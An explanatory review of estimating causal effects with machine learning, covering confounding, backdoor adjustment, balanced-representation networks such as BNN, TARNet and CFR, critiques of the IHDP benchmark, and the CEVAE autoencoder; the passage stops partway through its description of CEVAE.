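# Learning causal effects and counterfactuals with machine learning, and their use under dataset shift and in policy learning

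## Causal questions and when data can answer them

Causal inference is the study of the effects of actions, such as the effect of a drug on a patient's blood sugar, a training course on someone's job prospects, or a price on sales. The cleanest way to measure these effects is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who receives which treatment. Often an experiment would be too expensive or would harm someone, so researchers have only observational data, which are records of what people did and what happened to them afterwards. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the mathematics to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on experiments, which Donald Rubin extended to observational studies in 1974. Judea Pearl's causal graphs followed in the 1990s. Since the mid-2010s, machine-learning researchers have built neural networks to estimate causal effects, hoping that flexible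 models and large datasets would make the estimates specific enough to guide a choice for a single patient.

An ordinary predictive model doesn't answer causal questions, however accurate it is. European regions with more storks tend to have higher birth rates, so a model can predict birth rates rather well from the number of storks. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) points out that a government using this model for policy advice would wrongly conclude that importing storks raises the birth rate.

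### Two drugs and one patient

*Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (Johansson, Shalit and Sontag, 2016) uses the example of a hospital's records of diabetic patients, each of whom received one of two drugs, A or B. The treatment, T, is the drug, with T = 1 for A and T = 0 for B. The outcome, Y, is the patient's later blood sugar. The features, X, are what the hospital knew about the patient before treatment, such as lab tests and past diagnoses.

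Every patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the blood sugar she would have on drug A, and Y(0), the blood sugar she would have on drug B. The difference between them is the effect on her of taking A instead of B. The hospital sees only one of these outcomes. Switching her to the other drug next year would not reveal the other, because her condition will have changed by then.

Machine learning researchers call this problem bandit feedback, after the slot machine, which shows you the payout only for the arm you pulled. For example, an advertising company sees whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. An important difference is that the company usually knows the rule that picked the advertisement, because it wrote the rule, whereas nobody recorded how the hospital's doctors and patients chose between A and B.

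With the individual effect out of reach, researchers aim at averages:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference in outcomes between giving everyone A and giving everyone B. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same difference among patients with the same measured features. The ATE can be positive even when a treatment harms some patients. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a drug with a clearly positive average effect that helps 90% of patients but harms the other 10%, perhaps because of some hidden frailty. The CATE is more specific to each patient, but it is still an average, and two patients with the same measured features can respond differently.

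Several machine-learning papers nonetheless call the CATE the "individual treatment effect"; *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) uses the two names as synonyms. According to *Untangling Sample and Population Level Estimands in Bayesian Causal Computation* (2025), analysts who confuse the two effects by simulating one pair of outcomes for a patient at each step, and treating the difference as a draw of the CATE, overestimate the uncertainty in the CATE.

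### Confounding and the backdoor adjustment

Comparing average blood sugar in the two groups can mislead us about the drugs' effects. Suppose A costs more, so wealthier patients are more likely to take it. Wealth also affects health in other ways, so a difference in blood sugar may partly reflect wealth rather than the drugs. A variable that influences both treatment and outcome, as wealth does here, is called a confounder.

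Suppose, hypothetically, that drugs A and B work equally well, half the patients are affluent, and blood sugar averages 120 mg/dL among affluent patients and 160 mg/dL among the rest. If 80% of affluent patients and 20% of the others take A, and everyone else takes B, blood sugar averages 128 mg/dL in the A group and 152 mg/dL in the B group. A therefore appears to lower blood sugar by 24 mg/dL more than B, even though the drugs are equally effective.

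The remedy is to compare like with like, then average over the whole population:

E[Y(t)] = Σₓ E[Y | T = t, X = x] · P(X = x)

Here x runs over the levels of wealth. Both drugs now come out at 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 160 = 140, so the gap disappears. The raw comparison differs only in its weights, using the share of affluent patients within each drug group, P(X = x | T = t), where the formula uses the share in the population. The formula is called the backdoor adjustment, after Pearl's graphs, in which a backdoor path runs from treatment to outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment (drug ← wealth → blood sugar). Wang and colleagues note that epidemiologists were already using the formula in 1844, as "direct standardization".

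Adjusting for covariates X gives the right answer only under assumptions. The main one is that among patients with the same X, the choice of drug is independent of the potential outcomes. Statisticians call this ignorability, or the absence of unmeasured confounding, and nobody can verify it from the records alone. X has to block every non-causal route between drug and outcome, but it should leave out anything the drug changes, such as weight six months later, because adjusting for that would remove part of the effect being estimated.

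The formula also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each drug. If almost no men received A, the average for men on A rests on few cases or none, and a network's prediction for them is a guess. The treatment must also be one well-defined thing, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Vaccines violate this last condition because vaccinating one person also protects others nearby.

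*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic whose data have both confounding and missing overlap. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. The gap between the treatments is a free parameter in the model. If it is ten percentage points, the youngest 40% of patients would recover on treatment 0 and only the youngest 30% on treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better. But treatment 1 looks better in the records, where 37.5% of the patients who got it recover and nobody on treatment 0 does, because only the oldest patients get treatment 0. Privacy rules in the example hide patients' ages from the learner, but backdoor adjustment would not work even if ages were known, because patients of the same age all got the same treatment and there is no one to compare them with.

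### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions into three layers, which they associate with seeing, doing and imagining. For the diabetic patients they look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How high is blood sugar among patients who took A? | P(Y \| T = 1) |
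| Intervention | How high would it be if everyone had to take A? | P(Y \| do(T = 1)) |
| Counterfactual | This patient took A and her blood sugar stayed high. What would it have been on B? | P(Y(0) \| T = 1, Y = high) |

The "do" marks a treatment that someone imposes, rather than one patients and doctors chose. The chapter's main theorem is that, for almost any set of causal mechanisms, data from one layer alone do not settle questions at the layers above it. The backdoor adjustment can estimate the effect of an intervention from associations only because the analyst brings in outside knowledge about what causes what.

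The difference between interventional and counterfactual questions is easier to miss. In an example that Wang and colleagues borrow, someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you say heads and lose. The interventional effect of saying heads instead of tails is zero, since either call wins half the time. The counterfactual effect, given that you said heads and lost, is $10,000. Even a perfect randomised trial can't, in general, answer counterfactual questions. If half the patients given drug A recover, and so do half of those given drug B, the same people might recover on either drug, or each person might respond to exactly one. The trial results would look identical in both cases, because no trial observes both outcomes in one patient.

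Answering a counterfactual question requires something like a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and unobserved noise. *CausalProfiler* (2025) summarises the calculation as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring a patient's noise from what actually happened, action means replacing her treatment with the alternative, and prediction means running the equations again with the same noise.

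Many machine-learning papers use "counterfactual" in a weaker sense than this. Johansson and colleagues ask, "Would this patient have lower blood sugar had she received a different medication?" As worded, the question is about one woman and her history. Their network takes her features and the other drug as inputs and predicts an outcome for patients like her. It doesn't use her own outcome on the first drug. A predicted average under another treatment is an interventional quantity, and papers with "counterfactual inference" in the title very often estimate a CATE. A CATE is easier to estimate than an individual counterfactual, and it is usually what a doctor needs when choosing a treatment for the next patient.

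### Identification and estimation

Two different things can go wrong with an effect estimate, and only one of them gets better with more data.

Identification concerns whether the data could determine an effect in principle. Stith and colleagues roughly define an effect as identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two worlds that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same observable data also have the same effect. Estimation means calculating a good approximation of the effect from a finite sample. Regression, matching, reweighting and neural networks are all ways of estimating the same adjustment formula. An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true answer as the sample grows. (Causal papers also use "consistency" for an unrelated assumption, that a patient who took A shows the outcome Y(1).) No amount of data is enough to estimate an effect that isn't identifiable, and even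 an identifiable effect can be hard to estimate, for instance when there are hundreds of features and few patients share the same values.

An example in the appendix of a paper by Louizos and colleagues illustrates the second kind of failure. The paper introduced CEVAE, a neural network that tries to infer a hidden confounder from proxies, and the example shows why adjusting for the proxies instead doesn't work. All the variables are binary. The paper leaves the probabilities as symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative.

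- A hidden confounder U is a fair coin. Let it stand for wealth, with 1 for affluent.
- The treatment T agrees with U 80% of the time, so affluent patients mostly take A.
- A proxy X, say an affluent postcode, agrees with U 90% of the time.
- The outcome is Y = T XOR U, which is 1 when T and U differ and 0 when they match. Let 1 mean that blood sugar is under control.

So A works only for poorer patients and B only for affluent ones. It is odd medicine, but the arithmetic is easy.

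If everyone took A, the outcome would be 1 exactly when U = 0, which is half the time, so the true rate is 0.50. Among the patients who actually took A, only 20% have U = 0, so the raw rate is 0.20.

Suppose the analyst then adjusts for postcode as if it were the confounder. Among A-takers in poor postcodes, the share with U = 0 is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. In affluent postcodes it is 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. Each kind of postcode holds half the population, so the adjusted figure is the average of the two, 0.36. Adjusting for the proxy removes only some of the confounding, because within any postcode the patients on A are still richer than those on B. Louizos and colleagues show that the adjusted figure is right only if the treatment is assigned at random or the proxy tracks the confounder perfectly.

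There is a wrinkle here which they point out themselves. The example is symmetrical, so B gets the same wrong figures as A, and the errors cancel in the difference. Make the proxy lopsided, agreeing with U 90% of the time for affluent patients and 60% for poorer ones, and they no longer do:

| How the rate is computed | Everyone on A | Everyone on B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
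| Raw comparison | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Adjusting for the symmetrical proxy | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Adjusting for the lopsided proxy | 0.275 | 0.248 | 0.027 |

A spurious effect of 0.027 is small, but a million more patients won't shrink it.

Without further assumptions, no method can recover 0.50 from X, T and Y alone. A world in which postcode is the only confounder could produce exactly the same records, and in that world 0.36 would be the correct answer. The records do limit the possible answers. Half the patients took A and a fifth of them did well, which is 10% of all patients. The other half might all have done well on A, or none of them might have, so the true rate lies between 0.10 and 0.60. Finding such bounds is called partial identification. A more precise answer requires more information. For example, knowing how often the proxy is wrong is enough to recover 0.50.

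The example also has the same structure as the coin bet, except that the person betting has glimpsed the coin first. A patient on A whose blood sugar is not under control must have U = 1, so she would certainly have done well on B, even though the average effect in the population is zero.

### Dataset shift and policies

People usually estimate effects in order to use them for something else. One hope is that causal knowledge will keep predictions accurate under dataset shift, where the data a model is used on has a different distribution from the data it was trained on. In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but their relationship to the outcome stays the same, as when a model built in one town is used in another with older patients. In concept shift, the relationship itself changes, so the same features go with a different outcome, perhaps because a new diet programme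 has lowered everyone's blood sugar.

Johansson and colleagues observed that estimating an effect itself involves a covariate shift. The model trains on patients paired with the drug they got, then must predict outcomes for the same patients paired with the drug they didn't get. Decisions can also cause shift. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) studies prediction when the odds of treatment move away from those in the data. Even if patients' biology stays the same, a model that predicts blood sugar from features alone may start to fail when doctors prescribe drug A more freely.

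The other hope concerns policies. A policy π is a rule that assigns a treatment to each unit from its features, and its value is the average outcome if everyone followed it:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

When higher outcomes are better and treatment costs nothing, the best policy treats exactly those with a positive CATE.

Effect estimates might help under dataset shift because the body's response to a drug can stay the same when prescribing habits and the patient mix change, whereas a correlation that depends on those habits will change with them. They might help with policies because the choice between two treatments depends on the difference between their outcomes, which a prediction of the outcome under current practice doesn't provide.

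A biased estimate can still lead to a good decision. In the example with the symmetrical proxy, the true CATE of A is +0.80 in poor postcodes and −0.80 in affluent ones, while naive adjustment gives about +0.67 and −0.67. The signs are right, so the analyst still chooses the best rule based on postcode, which is to give A in poor postcodes and B in affluent ones. This rule brings 90% of patients under control, compared with 20% under the doctors' current habits, although she would have forecast only 69%. In the example of the clinic that treats by age, the bias leads to a worse decision. Treatment 1 looks better in the raw records, but giving it to everyone would get 30% of patients well when 40% was possible.

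## The balanced-representation network of 2016

When the records contain every confounder, the backdoor formula gives the quantity to calculate, but it still has to be estimated. Patients on drug A may differ from patients on drug B in hundreds of ways, and a model has to predict how each group would have done on the other's drug. Johansson and colleagues proposed training a balancing neural network (BNN) to represent patients in a way that makes the two groups look alike.

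### Effect estimation as covariate shift

In symbols, with x for the patient and t for the drug she took, the covariate shift in effect estimation looks like this:

Training pairs: P(x) · P(t | x)

Pairs to predict: P(x) · P(not t | x)

Both lines contain the same patients, but the second reverses their treatments. A follow-up paper, *Estimating individual treatment effect* (Shalit, Johansson and Sontag, 2016), describes the second line as a "topsy-turvy" world where doctors do the opposite of what they really did.

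In the earlier example, half the patients are affluent, and 80% of affluent patients but only 20% of the others take A. Affluent patients on B therefore make up only 10% of the training pairs but 40% of the pairs to predict. An ordinary learner minimises its average error over the training pairs, so errors on this group have little influence on what it learns.

Treating this as covariate shift means assuming that the outcome for a given x and t is the same in both worlds. That is true if x includes all the confounders and generally false otherwise, so the method applies only in the backdoor setting. Shalit and colleagues give examples of what must be measured in practice, such as a patient's wealth or a trainee's motivation. If the network is given postcode instead of wealth, as in the proxy example, its estimate of the recovery rate will approach 0.36 as the data grow, not the true 0.50.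 When the assumption holds, a flexible network without balancing would also reach the right answer given enough data. Balancing is meant to reduce the error when data are limited.

### The objective and the network

The network first turns x into a representation Φ(x), a list of numbers, and then a predictor h estimates the outcome from Φ(x) and t. The objective to minimise has three terms:

(1/n) Σᵢ |h(Φ(xᵢ), tᵢ) − yᵢ| + α · disc(Φ) + (γ/n) Σᵢ |h(Φ(xᵢ), 1 − tᵢ) − y_j(i)|

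The first term is the factual error, the average error on the outcomes the hospital saw.

The second is a penalty on the discrepancy between the training pairs and the reversed pairs, with α setting its strength. For any two predictors, we can compute their average disagreement on the training pairs and on the reversed pairs. The discrepancy is the largest gap between those two averages that any two predictors of the allowed kind can produce. When it is small, predictors that agree on the records can't disagree much about the missing outcomes. The penalty discourages the network from relying on features that separate the groups. If almost no men took A, for example, the network should rely less on sex when it predicts outcomes on A.

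The third term uses nearest neighbours. It pulls the prediction for each patient i on the drug they did not take towards the outcome of j(i), the most similar patient who took that drug.

Johansson and colleagues tried two networks. BNN-4-0 has four layers that build Φ(x), followed by a single linear output. BNN-2-2 has two layers before the treatment t enters and two after. The output of BNN-4-0 has the form w·Φ(x) + b·t, so switching t from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by b for every patient. BNN-2-2 can predict different effects for different patients, but the paper's theorem and its formula for the discrepancy cover only linear outputs.

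### The error bound

The theorem takes Φ as fixed and compares two linear regressions on top of it. One, β_F, is fitted to the observed outcomes. The other, β_CF, is the regression an analyst could have fitted if she had seen the outcomes in the reversed world. L is the average squared error, in either world. Both regressions are ridge regressions, which penalise large coefficients with strength λ. The theorem says:

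(λ/μr) · (L(β_F) − L(β_CF))² ≤ disc(Φ)

  + min_h (1/n) Σᵢ ( |h(Φ(xᵢ), tᵢ) − yᵢ| + |h(Φ(xᵢ), 1 − tᵢ) − y_j(i)| )

  + (K₀/n) Σ_treated d(i, j(i)) + (K₁/n) Σ_control d(i, j(i))

On the left, r measures the size of the representation and μ is a constant that depends on the loss. The first term on the right is the discrepancy. The second is the error of the best linear fit to both the observed outcomes and the neighbours' outcomes. An earlier line of the theorem uses the true counterfactual outcomes in the second term, but these are never observed, so this bound uses the neighbours' outcomes instead, which adds the third term. That term sums the distances d between patients and their neighbours, multiplied by K₀ and K₁, which limit how fast outcomes can change as features change. It is large when overlap is poor, and no choice of Φ can reduce it. The objective is a practical version of the first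 two terms.

The bound only limits the difference between two regressions, both of which could be bad. Shalit and colleagues, the same three researchers, later wrote that the bound is "not at all informative" about a representation's absolute quality.

For linear predictors the discrepancy has an exact formula. Let p be the share of patients treated, and μ₁ and μ₀ the average representations of the treated and control groups. Then

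disc(Φ) = |p − ½| + √((p − ½)² + ‖v‖²), where v = p·μ₁ − (1 − p)·μ₀

The paper concludes that minimising this amounts to matching the group means. That is right when half the patients are treated, but not in general. Suppose 20% are treated and the two means are identical, with length 1. Then v = 0.2μ − 0.8μ = −0.6μ, which has length 0.6, and the discrepancy is 0.3 + √(0.09 + 0.36), or about 0.97. Its minimum is 0.60, when v = 0. To get there, the network must make the treated mean four times the control mean or move both means to zero. (The paper prints p − ½ without the absolute value, which changes the two figures to 0.37 and 0 but leaves the problem in place.)

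This happens because reversing every prescription would mean treating 80% of patients instead of 20%. The reversed data would differ from the records even if treatment had been assigned at random and the groups needed no balancing. The example is realistic, since 19% of the children in the paper's main benchmark are treated.

### The IHDP and News experiments

Real data don't include the outcome a patient would have had under a different treatment, which is needed to check an estimated effect for that patient. Johansson and colleagues therefore tested the networks on semi-synthetic data, with real features and simulated outcomes.

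The first dataset comes from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised experiment that gave premature babies specialist child care and home visits. Jennifer Hill turned it into a benchmark in 2011. She removed the treated children of nonwhite mothers, a non-random subset, to imitate an observational study, and simulated the test scores. The resulting dataset has 747 children, 139 of them treated, and 25 covariates. The methods were evaluated on 1,000 simulated sets of outcomes.

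The second dataset, News, was created for the study. Its units are 5,000 New York Times articles, each represented by its counts of 3,477 vocabulary words, and the treatment is reading an article on a phone instead of a desktop computer. The simulation uses a topic model that represents each article as a mixture of 50 topics. The closer an article's mixture is to a randomly chosen "mobile" mixture, the more the reader gains from reading it on a phone, and the more likely she is to do so. Topic is therefore a confounder, and the methods have to infer it from the word counts. The dataset has 50 simulated versions.

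The main error measure is the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effect (PEHE). Despite the name, lower is better:

PEHE = √( (1/n) Σᵢ (estimated effectᵢ − true effectᵢ)² )

It is the typical error in a unit's estimated effect, measured in the same units as the outcome. For scale, the average effect on treated children in IHDP is 4.

| Method | PEHE on IHDP | PEHE on News |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5.8 | 3.3 |
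| BNN-4-0 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Plain network, no balancing | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| BART | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| BNN-2-2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

BART, or Bayesian additive regression trees, adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. BNN-2-2 ranked first on both datasets, but its lead over BART on IHDP was no bigger than the standard errors. Its lead on News was much clearer, although the authors ran BART with default settings and thought the large number of features had probably worsened its results. BART estimated the average effect slightly better on both datasets, with an error of 0.2 compared with 0.3 for BNN-2-2.

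BNN-4-0 estimated conditional effects about as badly as linear regression, as one would expect from a network that predicts the same effect for everyone. The theory covers this network but not the one that did well.

It is also hard to say how much the balancing contributed, because the plain network both lacks the penalty and takes in the treatment at the first layer instead of halfway through. The IHDP experiment that varied only α is a better test. The error was lowest around α = 1, which suggests that the penalty helps.

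The experiments differ from the method as described. They leave the nearest-neighbour term out of the networks because it didn't improve the results, and they use separate simulated datasets, where both outcomes are known for every unit, to choose hyperparameters such as α. The paper reports this and treats most of the competing methods the same way, but a hospital has no such data. *Perfect Match* (Schwab, Linhardt and Karlen, 2018) addresses this problem by returning to nearest neighbours. It chooses between models with an approximate PEHE, which uses the outcome of the most similar patient on the other drug in place of the missing outcome.

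### TARNet and counterfactual regression

Shalit and colleagues changed both the network and the penalty. The BNN takes the treatment as one extra number beside Φ(x), and when Φ(x) is long, the treatment can lose its influence on the prediction. The new network, called the treatment-agnostic representation network (TARNet), splits into two heads after the shared layers, one predicting outcomes under treatment and the other under control. Each patient's record updates the shared layers and the head for the treatment she received.

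Counterfactual regression (CFR, or CFRNet) adds a balance penalty to TARNet. The penalty is the distance between the distributions of Φ(x) in the treated and control groups. One version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Another uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the two groups' averages over a set of smooth functions. Either distance is zero when the distributions match, whatever the group sizes, which removes the problem with unequal groups.

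The new theorem bounds the error in the effects themselves:

PEHE² ≤ 2 · ( error on treated + error on controls + B · distance − 2σ² )

The two errors are squared errors on observed outcomes, σ² is the noise in the outcomes, and B is a constant that can't be calculated in practice and is absorbed into α. In a randomised trial the distance is zero, leaving two ordinary prediction problems. The theorem requires Φ to be one-to-one, meaning that no two different patients get the same representation.

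On new children in IHDP, the typical errors were:

| Method | PEHE | Error in the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| BNN | 2.1 | 0.42 |
| TARNet | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| CFR with MMD | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| CFR with Wasserstein | 0.76 | 0.27 |

TARNet has no balance penalty, yet its error is less than half that of the BNN, which has one. Adding the penalty to TARNet reduces its error from 0.95 to 0.76, so most of the improvement over the BNN came from changes other than balancing. The penalty made even less difference on Jobs, a benchmark built from a job-training trial. "Estimating individual treatment effect: generalization bounds and algorithms" attributes this to testing on randomised data.

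The BNN's error on children in the training sample was 2.2 in this paper and 1.6 in the original. Scores on IHDP aren't comparable across papers, even for the same method.

### When balancing discards a confounder

In the example with affluent and poorer patients, the two drugs work equally well, but the A group is 80% affluent and the B group 20%. Suppose wealth is the only feature. A representation that distinguishes affluent from poorer patients will have different distributions in the two groups. Perfect balance is possible only if Φ gives everyone the same value, which discards the confounder even though the hospital measured it. The best the network can then do is predict each drug group's average blood sugar, 128 for A and 152 for B, which reproduces the spurious effect of 24. Minimizing the factual error favors keeping wealth in the representation, since wealth predicts blood sugar,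 so the result depends on α.

The one-to-one condition in the CFR theorem rules this out, but the training doesn't enforce it. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, list 19 methods of this kind, only two of which encourage it. They distinguish two kinds of damage. If Φ merges patients who respond differently, the estimate is their average effect, which is less specific but still a genuine effect. If Φ loses a confounder, the estimate is biased, and even unlimited data won't correct it. Losing features that are pure noise or that influence only the choice of treatment does no harm.

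Forcing Φ to be one-to-one also has a drawback, because such a representation can't create overlap that wasn't already in the data, as Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. A representation that discards information can make two groups appear to overlap, but one can't tell from the objective whether it discarded the wrong information.

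Their example uses points in a square, where the label is 1 in the top half and 0 in the bottom half. The training points lie in the upper left and lower right, and the test points in the other two corners. If the network drops either coordinate, the two sets of points look identical, and the remaining coordinate predicts the training labels perfectly. The test predictions are all right if the network keeps the vertical coordinate and all wrong if it keeps the horizontal one. The training and test points don't overlap, so no method could solve this problem, but the network's objective is zero, a perfect score, in both cases.

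The same paper argues that balance is unnecessary. It is enough for the groups to cover the same kinds of patient, and the proportions can differ, as they do in the backdoor formula. The paper reports an experiment with a network trained to recognise handwritten digits while making its training and test images indistinguishable. The network did steadily worse as more digits were removed from the test set, even though the training images still covered everything in it and ordinary training would have been fine. The experiment used images, not treatments, but the objective has the same form.

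Researchers have answered the objection in several ways. The 2019 paper itself suggests making the network reconstruct x from Φ(x), so that Φ(x) has to keep most of the information in x.

*Counterfactual Representation Learning with Balancing Weights* (Assaad, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) reweights the patients, then balances the representation between the reweighted groups. It recommends weighting each patient by the probability that a similar patient would get the other drug. In the wealth example, affluent patients on A get a weight of 0.2 and poorer patients on A get 0.8. Since there are four times as many affluent patients on A as poorer ones, the weighted A group is half affluent, and so is the weighted B group. The representation can then be balanced and still retain wealth. This depends on good estimates of the treatment probabilities, and because those estimates are never perfect,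 the method also keeps a balance penalty.

Schwab and colleagues do not use the penalty. For every patient in a training batch, they add the patient from each other treatment group whose treatment probability is closest. This works for any number of treatments, and the network has one head for each.

Melnychuk and colleagues calculate how wrong a trained network's estimates might be, without changing the network. They compare the probability of treatment given all the features with the probability given only Φ(x). The more these differ, the more confounding the representation could have reintroduced, and the wider the bounds on the effect. In their experiments, decision rules that used these bounds to withhold a decision in uncertain cases made fewer errors than rules that followed the networks' estimates directly.

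### IHDP as a benchmark

After the 2016 and 2017 papers, IHDP became the standard test for new methods. TARNet's average error on it was 0.88, against 3.8 for causal forests, an established tree-based method that estimates effects directly and was already used by applied researchers in economics. In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) wanted to know why the gap was so large.

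The simulated outcomes follow these formulas:

Without treatment: μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β)

With treatment: μ₁(x) = xβ − ω

Here A is a fixed offset, and each run draws new coefficients β, most of which are zero. The constant ω is set so that the average effect on the treated is 4. Both formulas depend on x through the same sum xβ, which suits a network whose two heads share a representation. The exponential also rises steeply at one end, where forests extrapolate badly.

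Across 100 of the runs, the standard deviation of the true effects ranges from 0.04 in one run to 51.51 in another. Errors are largest in the runs with the most varied effects, so those few runs dominate the average. Suppose one method has an error of 0.3 in 95 runs and 20 in the other five, and a second method has errors of 0.5 and 10. The first is more accurate in 95 of the 100 runs, but its average error is higher, at 1.29 against 0.98. Something similar happens on IHDP, where forests have lower errors than the networks in the runs whose effects vary little. The runs that dominate the average are also the least believable, because in them child care greatly harms some children, which doesn't fit the original trial.

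Curth and colleagues then changed one formula, adding μ₀(x) to the treated outcome so that the effect became a simple linear function. After this change, causal forests did best throughout, and the networks lost their clear advantage over forests.

This comparison of networks and forests deliberately left out CFR's balance penalty, but it also weakens the original evidence for balancing, because the IHDP scores of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.9 are averages over the same kind of runs. The problem also appears in simulations from a 2016 competition, known as ACIC 2016. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021), a workshop version of the work, found that a forest's error in these simulations often varied more between runs of one setting than between different kinds of forest.

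Curth and colleagues suggest that researchers keep using simulation, which is still the best way to find out why one method beats another, but supplement it with other tests, each with its own weaknesses. One is to add a simulated effect to real untreated outcomes. Another is to use data that come close to showing both the treated and the untreated outcome, as with pairs of twins.

### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

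*Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) compares the whole family on IHDP. On new children, the BNN has an error of 2.37, TARNet 1.78 and CFR 1.77. The T-learner, which fits a separate model to each treatment group, has an error of 1.81, and the X-learner, which then models the effects directly, 1.73. The standard error is 0.15 for the BNN and between 0.03 and 0.07 for the others, so the 2016 network is clearly less accurate, and CFR's balance penalty makes no visible difference.

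TARNet itself still performs well on some tasks. *Composable Causality* (2026) tested four estimators on simulated time series, and TARNet had the lowest error on both versions of the task, at 0.49 and 0.43. The paper attributes this to TARNet's "representation-balancing objective", but TARNet as Shalit and colleagues defined it has no such objective, and the simulations assigned treatment at random, so there was no confounding to remove. The shared layers and separate heads are a more likely explanation.

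*GeoACE* (2026) includes TARNet and both versions of CFR among its eleven baselines. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) uses IHDP as one of four benchmarks, and finds that traditional estimators sometimes perform best on a single dataset but perform inconsistently across the four.

A much larger study suggests that an estimator that comes first may still be inaccurate. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) ran 16 modern estimators of conditional effects on 43,200 variants of 12 datasets. In 62% of cases, the estimates were less accurate than assuming that the treatment had no effect on anyone. The published version reports that even on datasets where at least one estimator beat that assumption, 80% of estimates were worse than giving everyone the same effect, which is all that BNN-4-0 could do.

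## CEVAE, an autoencoder that infers a hidden confounder

A balanced representation does not help when the hospital never recorded the confounder. In the proxy example, adjusting for postcode instead of wealth gave an estimated success rate of 0.36 for drug A, when the true rate was 0.50. Louizos and colleagues introduced the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) in 2017. It tries to infer the missing confounder from the recorded variables that it affects, and then adjusts for the inferred version.

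Earlier statistical methods for handling a hidden confounder provably work, but they assume either that the confounder has a known number of categories or that every relationship in the data is linear with normally distributed noise. In practice, analysts don't know what form the confounder takes. Socio-economic status, for example, might be a set of classes, a continuous scale, or two separate factors, one financial and one educational. CEVAE was meant to work in any of these cases, provided the records contain plenty of proxies.

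### How a variational autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the record from that list. If the rebuilt record is close to the original, the list contains most of the record's information.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling proposed in work published in 2014, adds probability to this. It assumes that every record x came about in two steps. First, chance picked a hidden list of numbers z from a standard normal distribution, p(z). Then chance picked the record from a distribution p(x | z) that depends on z. Researchers call z the latent variable. For images of handwritten digits, it might come to represent the slant and thickness of the pen strokes. The decoder is the network that turns z into p(x | z), and training should find the decoder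 that makes the real records as probable as possible:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

The integral covers every possible z, and with a neural network inside it there is no practical way to calculate it exactly. But most values of z could hardly have produced this particular record, so the encoder narrows the search. For each record it outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution q(z | x) over the plausible values. This gives a lower bound that a computer can estimate:

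log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right measures reconstruction, meaning how probable the decoder makes the real record when z is drawn from the encoder's distribution. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the standard normal. It is zero when the encoder returns the standard normal regardless of the record, and it grows as the encoder's distribution becomes more specific, so it penalizes storing information in z. Training adjusts both networks to raise the bound.

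If part of z improves the reconstruction by less than it adds to the KL penalty, training with this objective tends to leave that part unused, which is known as posterior collapse. The objective also favors any z that describes the records compactly, whether or not z represents the confounder.

### The model and its use on a new patient

CEVAE assumes a particular causal graph. The hidden confounder z influences the proxies x, the treatment t and the outcome y, and the treatment also influences the outcome. In the diabetes example, wealth affects the postcode, the choice of drug and the later blood sugar. The decoder has a separate part for each of these:

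p(x, t, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(t | z) · p(y | t, z)

The outcome part copies TARNet, with one head for each treatment, except that its input is z instead of the patient's features. The encoder, q(z | x, t, y), uses the treatment and outcome as well as the proxies, because they are also evidence about the confounder. A patient on the expensive drug is more likely to be affluent. The bound has the same form as before, summed over patients:

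Σ ( E_q[log p(x | z) + log p(t | z) + log p(y | t, z)] − KL(q(z | x, t, y) ‖ p(z)) )

A new patient raises a difficulty, since she has no treatment or outcome yet for the encoder to use. Louizos and colleagues therefore train two auxiliary networks alongside the others. One predicts the treatment from the features, q(t | x), and the other predicts the outcome from the features and the treatment, q(y | x, t). The effect for a new patient then takes four steps:

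1. The auxiliary networks guess which drug the hospital would have given her, and how she would have done on it.
2. The encoder combines these guesses with her features and returns a distribution for z, from which the computer draws a value.
3. The decoder predicts her outcome from this z, once on drug A and once on drug B.
4. The computer repeats this for 100 draws of z and averages. The difference between the two averages is the estimated CATE.

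The average approximates a version of the backdoor formula with z as the confounder:

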